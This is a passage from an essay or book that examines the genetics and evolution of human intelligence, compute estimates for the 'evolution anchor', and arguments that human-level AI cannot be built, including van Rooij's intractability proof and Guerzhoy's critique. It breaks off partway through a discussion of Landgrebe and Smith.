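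The best polygenic score for cognitive abilities in *Polygenic score prediction* explains 11% of the variance. IQ scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points. Using a score that explains 11% of the variance reduces that error to 15 × √0.89, or about 14.2 points.

The scores are more useful for comparing large groups of people. In one American sample, 7% of those in the lowest tenth on Okbay and colleagues' score had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth.

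The score had only 11% to 15% as much predictive power in people of African ancestry as in people of European ancestry. This gap does not measure any difference in average ability. Part of the loss occurs because the correlations between genetic markers and the variants that cause differences in intelligence vary between populations. A score based on the causal variants themselves should lose less accuracy, so the drop suggests that these studies are far from identifying mechanisms.

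### Comparing siblings

Genetic variants can be associated with intelligence or schooling in the general population for reasons other than their effects on the person who carries them. Parents with variants that favour long schooling may also provide a home that encourages it. Some variants are more common in prosperous regions, and educated people tend to marry each other.

Comparisons within families remove most of these influences. A parent passes on one of two copies of each stretch of DNA at random, so chance determines which siblings inherit a variant. If siblings who inherit it tend to stay in school longer than those who don't, the variant or DNA near it is probably a cause.

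Okbay and colleagues found that such direct effects accounted for only 31% of the predictive power of their score for schooling, compared with 68% for a score that predicts cognitive performance. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) estimated the total share of variance that common variants account for. For schooling, this share fell from about 14% in the general population to 7% within families, while for cognitive performance it stayed at 19%. In *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026), the share of the scores' predictions of school achievement attributed to the environment varies from 10% to 65%.

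The two studies disagree about cognitive performance partly because one measured a particular score and the other measured the combined effect of all common variants. Both still suggest that genetic influences on cognitive tests are mostly direct. Much of what the larger studies of schooling have detected reflects families and places, and so has little to do with how brains work.

### What heritability leaves out

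Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Researchers have traditionally estimated the heritability of general intelligence by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. Estimates from twin and sibling studies range from 60% to 80%.

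*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people. The method relies on small differences in how much DNA unrelated people share. If pairs who share more also have more similar scores, researchers can estimate how much all the measured variants together contribute to differences in scores.

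| What the estimate counts | Share of variance in cognitive scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best polygenic score | Up to 11% | *Polygenic score prediction* |
| All common variants | 16% | Van den Berg and colleagues |
| All common variants, within families | 19% | Tan and colleagues |
| Common and rare variants in complete genomes | 33% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| Similarity between relatives in UK Biobank | 41% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
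| Twin and sibling studies | 60% to 80% | Cited by van den Berg and colleagues |

Measurement error in the short UK Biobank test explains part of the gap between 33% and the twin estimates. If 60% of the variance in test scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise, the heritability of the underlying ability is 33% ÷ 0.6, or 55%. The twin figures may also be too high. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that estimates based on family resemblance include an unknown amount of influence from shared environment. It finds that three newer methods give an average heritability of about 30% across many traits.

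Whichever figure is right, geneticists can measure DNA's total contribution without knowing which variants are responsible. Wainschtein and colleagues write that the nature and effect size of most causal variants are still largely unknown.

Even a complete list of those variants would leave out most of the brain's design, because heritability only concerns differences between people. For example, the number of legs a person has shows low heritability even though genes build legs, because nearly everyone is born with two and most people with fewer have had an accident or an illness. If everybody had the same genome, the heritability of intelligence would be zero, but people could still talk and do mathematics. Association studies cannot detect anything that all people share, which includes most of what an engineer would want to know.

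Damaged genes reveal a little more about the shared design, because they show what happens when a nearly universal part stops working. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare, mostly damaging variants affect test scores, and in all 26 the variants lowered scores. One of the genes, *PCLO*, helps neurons send signals across synapses. The 45 people with a damaged copy scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on average, or about 11 IQ points.

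This shows that *PCLO* matters, but not what the brain does with the signals. *Beyond Mendel*, a critique of genetic methods, accepts that studying mutations can identify genes capable of "making or breaking" a trait, but argues that this approach greatly oversimplifies how people come to differ. The approach reveals even less about how the brain works, just as cutting a computer's power cable shows that the cable is necessary but reveals nothing about the software.

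### Human and ape genomes

Comparing species can reveal genetic features that all people share but other apes lack. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) provides nearly complete sequences for six species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the gorilla, two orangutan species and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Earlier sequences had gaps in long repetitive stretches. When researchers compared the new sequences, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape's genome had no simple one-to-one match. Slightly more than 1,000 genes had appeared, multiplied or disappeared compared with humans.

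The difference that matters for the brain is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The unmatched DNA includes repetitive material in the middles and at the ends of chromosomes, but also regions rich in duplicated genes. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* aligned eight human sequences with twelve from other apes to find changes specific to humans as a species. With sequences from several people, the researchers could separate differences between species from differences between individuals.

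The most promising genetic changes affect how many neurons the brain produces. According to *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is three times as large as the chimpanzee's. Its neurons come from progenitors, cells that divide in the growing brain. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* lists at least five families of duplicated genes that may have helped the frontal cortex expand. Some increase the number of progenitors. Another, *SRGAP2C*, makes synapses mature later and increases their density.

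*NOTCH2NL* arose from an incomplete copy of an older gene, *NOTCH2*. Egyes and Gokhman (2026) explain in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* that the human versions interfere with signals that *NOTCH2* and related genes control. Progenitor cells then keep copying themselves for longer before turning into neurons. This gene family probably also multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas, so extra copies alone do not produce a human brain.

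Researchers have tested *ARHGAP11B*, another partial copy found only in humans, in several ways:

- In mouse embryos, it increased the number of basal progenitors, a type that is important for a large neocortex. In half the cases the normally smooth mouse cortex developed folds, as *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports.
- In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that it extended the period in which neurons form and added neurons to the upper layers of the cortex.
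- In marmoset fetuses, a natural level of the gene's activity produced a larger and more folded neocortex.
- Mice that carried the gene into adulthood had a larger neocortex and better cognitive abilities than ordinary mice.
- In organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, the gene ensures human-like numbers of basal progenitors, according to *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

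These experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than a statistical association, because the researchers added the gene themselves. But the improved mice did not approach human intelligence, and the marmosets were fetuses, so nobody could test their behaviour. The timing also suggests that other changes were necessary. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* dates *ARHGAP11B* to about 5 million years ago, soon after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, while most of the cortex's expansion happened in the last 2 million years. Egyes and Gokhman conclude that the genetic changes behind that expansion "remain poorly understood".

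### Bostrom's few basic parameters

In 1998 Bostrom suggested that humans' distinctive abilities might come from "relatively simple changes in just a few basic parameters" of a brain that other mammals largely share. If so, researchers would not have to copy a separate inborn circuit for each ability.

Bostrom's main evidence was the cortex's flexibility. In a 1988 experiment, Sur and colleagues rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, and cells there came to respond to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can process touch signals during Braille reading, and other regions can often take over when a child's cortex is damaged. He noted that older parts of the brain are less flexible. No other region can replace the hippocampus, and people who lose it can no longer learn new facts.

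He also pointed out that the cortex has similar layers, cells and connections in all its regions, and even in different species. He argued that evolution had too little time in the human line to add much detailed knowledge to the cortex.

The obvious objection is that whales and dolphins have a much larger cortex than ours, yet seem to lack abstract language. Bostrom described an experiment in which a dolphin learned to work a machine that released fish on both sides of a net. The researchers then moved that dolphin to the other side of the net and put a second dolphin next to the machine. The second dolphin took just as long to learn, although the first would have got fish too by explaining what to do.

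Bostrom accepted that brain size was not enough, but he thought whatever else was needed could be simple. For instance, humans, unlike dolphins, might have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He thought it more likely that the human cortex had some new structures, which a few simple changes could have produced. He had no evidence for either explanation, so his answer to the objection shows only that a simple explanation is possible.

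The newer genetic work gives the idea some support. *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B* behave rather like settings, affecting how much cortex grows without specifying a circuit for grammar or planning. Small changes in timing can have large effects. If every progenitor divides into two new progenitors one extra time before making neurons, the final number of neurons doubles. But researchers have mostly studied genes that affect size, because extra cells are much easier to detect than a change in how the cortex learns.

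The ferret experiment is also weaker evidence than Bostrom needed. It shows that one region of cortex can do another's work, but that would be true whether every region started with the same simple circuit or the same very complicated one. Even if only a few settings separate humans from chimpanzees, those settings adjust a brain that already works, so an engineer starting from nothing would still need the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain.

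### From a gene to an algorithm

To turn a genetic discovery into a computer program, researchers would have to follow its effects through several steps. *NOTCH2NL* is one of the best-studied cases:

1. **Gene to protein.** Cells translate DNA into protein by a known code, and biologists can read the sequence of the shortened protein directly from the gene.
2. **Protein to cell.** The protein interferes with signals between cells and keeps progenitors dividing. Biologists had to discover this by experiment.
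3. **Cell to brain.** More progenitors can produce more neurons and a larger cortex. Animals and organoids show this in outline, mostly for the early stages of growth.
4. **Brain to circuit.** Nobody knows in any detail which connections the additional neurons make in a human brain, or how those connections differ from a chimpanzee's.
5. **Circuit to algorithm.** Neuroscientists have no agreed account of what such circuits calculate or what rule they use to learn.

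Researchers understand the first two steps well and the third partly, but they know little about the fourth. Association studies link the first step directly to a test score and leave out everything between. Even if geneticists found every variant that affects intelligence, a programmer would still not know what learning rule to write.

More data of the same kind would not fill this gap. Biologists have the genome and wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour. The phrase "only needs to be discovered" therefore reduces several unsolved scientific problems to one search through the genome.

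### Whether AI needs the genetic route

Developers built today's AI systems without solutions to these problems from genetics or neuroscience. Genetic research on intelligence did not contribute to the transformer, and these systems learn in a way that Bostrom expected to be inadequate.

That method is backpropagation, which gradient descent uses to trace errors back to individual weights. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed corrections it needs, except for specialised tasks. He hoped neuroscientists would find the brain's learning rules, perhaps including Hebbian learning, in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger.

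Neither difficulty stopped developers, who now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of weights. Ordinary text supplies the corrections, because each prediction of the next word can be checked against the word that actually follows. Developers found a workable design for learning from language without knowing how the brain does it.

This weakens the genetic argument as an account of how AGI will come about, but it also means that slow progress from genes to algorithms is a poor reason to think AGI is impossible. The brain shows that a physical system can have human intelligence. Researchers can take encouragement from that without copying the brain, just as Deep Blue's developers did not need to know which genes make a good chess player.

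The brain could still be a useful model where AI remains weak, such as in learning from experience over long periods. If engineers can't find their own solution, they may want to know how synapses store new memories without erasing old ones. Recordings of living neurons and experiments on synapses would address that question more directly than finding another thousand genetic variants, each associated with a difference of a week or two in schooling.

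## What evolution shows about finding intelligence

A search for a design needs some way to tell which unfinished designs are promising. Natural selection relied only on a crude test, whether an animal left descendants, yet it produced human intelligence. Several writers conclude that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce comparable intelligence.

Chalmers argues from two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI within centuries. He defends the second by pointing out that evolution works without foresight, so people should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Moravec made a similar comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers also lists possible objections, which are that evolution might have needed supernatural help,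 a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

The argument from evolution proves that a design for human intelligence exists and that a physical process can find it. It also suggests that the search offers clues, since at least one route, the one our ancestors took, leads from simple nerve nets to the human brain through designs that worked at every step. But the argument doesn't show how much computing the route requires, how long it takes, or how often the same process would fail if it started again.

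Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, so engineers will manage it by some method. This version needs independent grounds for optimism about engineers, and anyone with enough of that optimism would not need the evolutionary argument. In the second, people rerun something like evolution on fast computers, so the obstacle is computing power. Both versions fail if human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke.

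### Why our existence is weak evidence

Everyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, no matter how rarely that happens. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Suppose the universe has a trillion suitable planets, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first: intelligence arises on 90% of them (900 billion planets), or on one in a billion (1,000 planets). An astronomer who picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have overwhelming evidence for the first hypothesis, which makes the discovery 900 million times as likely (0.9 ÷ 10⁻⁹). We did not pick Earth at random, so finding intelligent life here does not give us the same evidence.

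Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and two rules have the most support:

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).** A person should reason like someone picked at random from all observers of a certain kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings. On both hypotheses, 100% of those beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet. The odds stay at 1 to 1.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).** Observers should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If every inhabited planet has the same population, the odds become 900 billion to 1,000, or 900 million to 1, exactly as for the astronomer.

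SIA therefore saves the evolutionary argument, but it has strange consequences. If biologists found evidence that favoured the rare hypothesis by a million to one, a believer in SIA would still put the odds at 900 to 1 against it. Even more strangely, Shulman and Bostrom point out that a believer in SIA who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

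SIA fits best with intelligence evolving fairly reliably but slowly, rather than as easily as possible. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few observers would find that it took about 4.5 billion years, as we do.

It seems unwise to base a conclusion about engineering on such a contested rule. Under SSA, the details of Earth's history matter more, because the selection effect hides only some of them.

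### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that we will find whatever steps our own ancestors needed, but not that other animals took similar steps. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Bats have it and our ancestors didn't need it, so finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 100. The same reasoning applies to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

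The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have some sense of number. So it was probably not extremely hard for evolution to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

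Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution. Crow intelligence might rest on algorithms that cannot be extended to human level, much as a chess program cannot be extended to conversation. All these animals also inherited some of the same biology from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The basic nervous system could likewise be a lucky development that all these animals inherited.

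No other lineage has converged on human abilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems that those abilities are hard to evolve, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Humans already occupy that niche and have driven many species to extinction.

### The timing of evolutionary steps

The physicist Brandon Carter took the late appearance of intelligence on Earth as evidence that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably stay habitable for only about another billion. Before looking at this record, we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a planet. It could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared much earlier on Earth, so its late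 appearance makes it likelier that the typical time is far longer.

The same dates limit how many unlikely steps there could have been. A "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Hanson compared such steps to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. We hear only about the people who succeed. One lock might take 10 hours on average and another 100, but for those people both take about the same fraction of an hour, and a similar amount of time is left at the end.

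In this model, if success requires n hard steps and the planet is habitable for a total time T, the chance that a successful planet finishes by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. With t at 4.5 billion years and T at 5.6 billion:

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.00000003% |

So Earth's history probably did not include dozens of hard steps. Hard steps would also tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This fits the genetic evidence that the human brain is largely a modified ape brain.

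But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A lock that takes a million years on average to open would look just like one that takes ten hours. The model also doesn't account for dead ends. If the first nervous system to evolve usually blocks better designs, most planets could never evolve intelligence, while the timing on the lucky ones would still look normal.

The implications for AI depend on which evolutionary steps required luck. Engineers can skip the origin of life and the evolution of complex cells, however improbable those were. They would have more to worry about if the improbable step was the evolution of neurons or the change that separated humans from other apes. Evidence from other animals makes the long stretch of evolution between those two steps look manageable.

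### The computing done by evolution

Even if evolution would usually succeed, rerunning it might cost too much. Cotra estimated the cost for the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since nervous systems appeared by the computing that all of them did each second. Most of the total comes from nematodes, the group of mostly tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*:

- 10²¹ nematodes × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10²⁵ FLOP/s
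- 10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Later accounts sometimes give other totals for the anchor, such as Astral Codex Ten's 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the 10⁴¹ in Cotra's report. The Colossus 2 data centre would need about a trillion years at its peak rate to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The worms contribute so much computing because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as the nematodes. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, who would have performed only a thousandth as much. Insects may deserve more attention than Cotra gave them. Shulman and Bostrom put the world's insect neurons at 10²⁴, a deliberately high figure. If each does as much computing as a worm's neuron, about 33 FLOP/s, insects contribute three times as much as nematodes. That would raise the total about fourfold, which is still less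 than the uncertainty in the worm population, which could be ten times larger or smaller.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution with 10²⁵ neurons in one year would take a computer with 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the inputs they list give a low end nearer 10³⁴. Over a year, 10³⁴ FLOP/s adds up to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's total. Their high end is ten billion times greater than 10³⁴ because it assumes a much more detailed model of each neuron.

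### The missing environment

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's total includes the computation done by neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation would have to calculate that too, just as a program that trains by playing Go has to keep track of the board.

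The size of the omission depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. The video game Minecraft needs hardware with about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Running one copy for the whole of evolution would add almost nothing to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but running one for each of 10²¹ worms would bring the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If the environment instead used as much computing as all the brains together, it would have 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which seems like plenty if the simulation can ignore most of what happens in the soil. Sempere did not claim to know which comparison is right.

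Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, also failed to settle it, and collected other people's revisions instead:

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ | Earth's energy supply, converted at the efficiency of a human body or brain |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | Activity of all nervous systems |
| Ege Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | Earth's energy supply, starting from Landauer's minimum |
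| Cotra's figure with Erdil's largest allowance for luck | 10⁴⁷ | As Cotra, but for a planet that was unusually fortunate |
| The blogger Meandering Moose | 10⁶⁰ | Every atom in living things and their surroundings |

Erdil began with the number of bits that Earth's yearly energy supply could erase at the physical minimum energy per bit, about 10⁴⁷. He then cut this by roughly eleven orders of magnitude, mainly because real processes are inefficient and most of the energy does not go into evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt considered energy a firmer starting point than a count of worms, but they admitted that it does not solve Sempere's problem, which is that simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. The atomic estimate errs in the other direction, since evolving intelligence seems unlikely to depend on the position of every atom.

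Erdil's allowance for luck draws on a model by Hanson in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces an expanding civilisation. The allowance is smaller than that figure suggests. A computer would not have to simulate 10²⁰ planets to match that luck, because one long search usually achieves much more than many short ones with the same total computing. Erdil also argued that no allowance is necessary if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last 10 million years, because hard steps would be about 300 million years apart.

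### Whether the total is an upper bound

Karnofsky and others value the biological anchors for setting limits. Cotra put the chance that training would need more computing than evolution used at about 10%, and said 25% would be defensible, so even the evolution anchor, which looks like the safest limit, may be too low. Cotra's report also mentions possible omissions from the estimate, such as the precursors of neurons and the DNA of early animals, which might take more computing to simulate than the animals' few neurons.

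The total is an upper bound only if a second run would probably succeed, an environment that takes little compute to simulate is good enough, and simple models of neurons capture what matters. Nobody has established any of these, so 10⁴¹ is better treated as a high estimate than as a guarantee. Even Sempere, who had found the anchor unusually persuasive, thought the objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%.

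### How much engineers could save

There are good reasons to expect engineers to need far less than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and a cleverer animal could still lose out if its brain used too much food or took too long to mature. Lethal mutations kept recurring because evolution kept no record of earlier failures. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and many animals died for reasons unrelated to ability. Engineers can test directly for the skills they want, make the tests gradually harder and drop a design that has stopped improving.

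Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could not tell which. Some shortcuts would also fail. Using robots in the real world, for instance, would remove the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to run at normal speed, and important evolutionary changes might take millions of years. Jennifer Lin, a reviewer of Cotra's report whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, added that evolution explored a much wider range of designs than AI researchers do, including brains whose wiring changes during life. A more efficient search will not find the right design if it lies outside the range that engineers explore.

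Experience since then suggests that developers can find intelligence with far less computation than evolution used. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, training GPT-4 took as much computation as about two seconds of evolution, while evolution took far longer than that after the first neurons appeared to produce anything that could write an essay. But GPT-4 learned from text by people whose brains had already evolved, and the two seconds leave out the computation needed to produce those brains. Developers already have that text, so they do need less computation than evolution did, at least for abilities that people have written about.

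## Arguments that human-level AI cannot be built

So far the evidence has mostly concerned how much work it would take to build human-level AI. Some critics argue that nobody can build it, or that building it would take longer than anyone could wait. Their arguments attack different premises of the case for inevitability, and most of them predict something about how AI will perform:

| Argument | Premise it attacks | Prediction |
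|---|---|---|
| Learning to behave like a person is too hard a computing problem | 4, that researchers can discover the design | AI looks human in casual tests but fails careful ones, however much computing it uses |
| People can see mathematical truths that a machine cannot prove | 1, that a computer could match the brain | Some mathematical insight stays out of AI's reach |
| The brain is too complex to model | 1 and 4 | AI fails at open-ended tasks such as conversation |
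| The brain does not compute | 1 | None, unless the critic names a task that computers cannot do |
| Computer chips are near their limits | 3, extended to training, and 5 | Progress slows as hardware stops improving |

### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist. But they claim to have proved that machine learning cannot produce one in a realistic amount of time.

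They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each piece of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a question and a person might give any of 10 of them. A program that replied at random would seem human 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer (n is their length in binary digits), but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its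 chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the length of the input, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰, or 13 years of work for the Colossus 2 data centre. At n = 120 it would take 14 million years, and a computer twice as fast could handle an input only one digit longer in the same time. This is why van Rooij and colleagues think more computing power cannot close the gap between AI and people.

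Their proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. They start from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which is true sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, on standard assumptions. The reduction then goes as follows:

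1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human behaviour.
2. Give it the strings from the puzzle as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. No fast method can do that, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole. They call any AI built in the next few decades a "decoy" and reject the claim that AGI is inevitable.

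### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy says he thinks the proof fails at the second step. He points out that the reduction needs a method that works for any data a computer can quickly generate. A method that learns from human behaviour might not work on the puzzle's strings, which have nothing to do with people. The proof shows that no universal method exists, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions cannot be learned from examples, and the proof does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

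To show the error, he replaces human behaviour with something easy. Suppose Dr Ingenia has to learn to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also imply that this task is intractable, although a beginner could write the program in a few minutes.

A defender might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that really is unlearnable. One candidate is calculating a cryptographic hash function, which a patient person could do with pen and paper. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the output. But learning it might become easy if the data included the person's written steps or a published program for the function. Guerzhoy also notes that real learning methods have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more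 easily than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images.

Children are also a problem for the proof. Within a few years, they learn to talk and behave like other people, partly from examples. They can do this because they inherit biases that suit the human world instead of starting as universal learners. The genome can hold at most 750 megabytes of these biases. It is an open question whether engineers can find equally good ones, and the theorem does not address it.

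Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language were truly intractable, evolution could have done it only by an exponentially unlikely accident, unless hard problems of this kind have fast solutions after all. Such an accident is harder to dismiss than he suggests, since only planets where it happened would have anyone to discuss it. But the argument also illustrates the difference between one case and a general rule. An intractability result describes how the required computation grows as situations get longer, without giving the amount required at the size human brains deal with.

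The dispute continues. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, published Guerzhoy's criticism of it in 2026. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from June of that year, repeats the claim that approximating human cognition is intractable. I think Guerzhoy is clearly right about the flaw, but he did not prove that learning human behaviour is tractable.

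The performance of language models also counts against the theorem as van Rooij and colleagues interpret it. Writing is a human behaviour. A language model picks each token from tens of thousands of possibilities, and it picks one that a person might have written far more often than it would by chance. For written language, at least, machine learning has met the low standard that the theorem supposedly puts out of reach.

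Their prediction about careful tests has held up better. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) reports that children were better than language models at applying analogies to unfamiliar material. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a new test on which some newer models did worse than older ones. Neither result shows that more training cannot close these gaps. AGI also only has to match what people can do, not behave like a person. A model that learns mathematics by being rewarded for correct proofs is solving a different problem from Dr Ingenia's.

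### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument against premise 1 comes from mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. He showed how to construct, for any such system M that covers basic arithmetic, a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when M cannot prove it. If M proved G, G would be false. So if M proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

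J. R. Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, and so can do something M cannot. They argued that the same reasoning works for any machine that proves theorems, so no machine can match the mathematician. Penrose concluded that the brain might still compute in some sense, but not in a way that an ordinary computer could reproduce.

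According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), the argument has to assume that the ideal mathematician never accepts a false statement of the relevant kind, can tell that M is sound (that it proves only truths), and is being compared with one fixed machine, not one that keeps improving.

The standard reply is that real people do not meet these conditions. Mathematicians make mistakes, so Gödel's theorem does not separate them from machines that also make mistakes. The mathematician also has to know that M is sound to know that G is true. Claiming to know this may be reasonable for a small set of axioms, but nobody could check the soundness of a program as complicated as a human mind. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can conclude only that G is true if M is consistent, and M can prove that too.

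*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It argues that training can never remove every undecidable statement, because each round changes the weights and so produces a new finite system with an undecidable statement of its own. This may be correct, but the same would be true of a person whose brain is a finite system that changes with experience. To show that AI must fall short of people, a critic would need a statement that people can settle and machines cannot, and nobody has produced one.

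Recent results make such an example look less likely. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Nautilus, the model came up with the main idea and leading mathematicians verified it, and language models solved many other decades-old problems in the same months. Mathematical insight, which was Lucas and Penrose's best example of something machines lack, is now one of AI's strengths. These results do not refute their argument, because they could still reply that some other truth remains out of machines' reach.

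### Whether the brain is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Their argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
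4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

They use "complex system" to mean a system with many parts whose behaviour cannot be averaged over space and time without losing information, and whose next step depends on more than the last one or two. They conclude that any approximate model of such a system will drift exponentially far from reality. One of their examples is turbulence. They consider it among the simplest complex systems, yet mathematicians still cannot model it well enough to calculate its flows.

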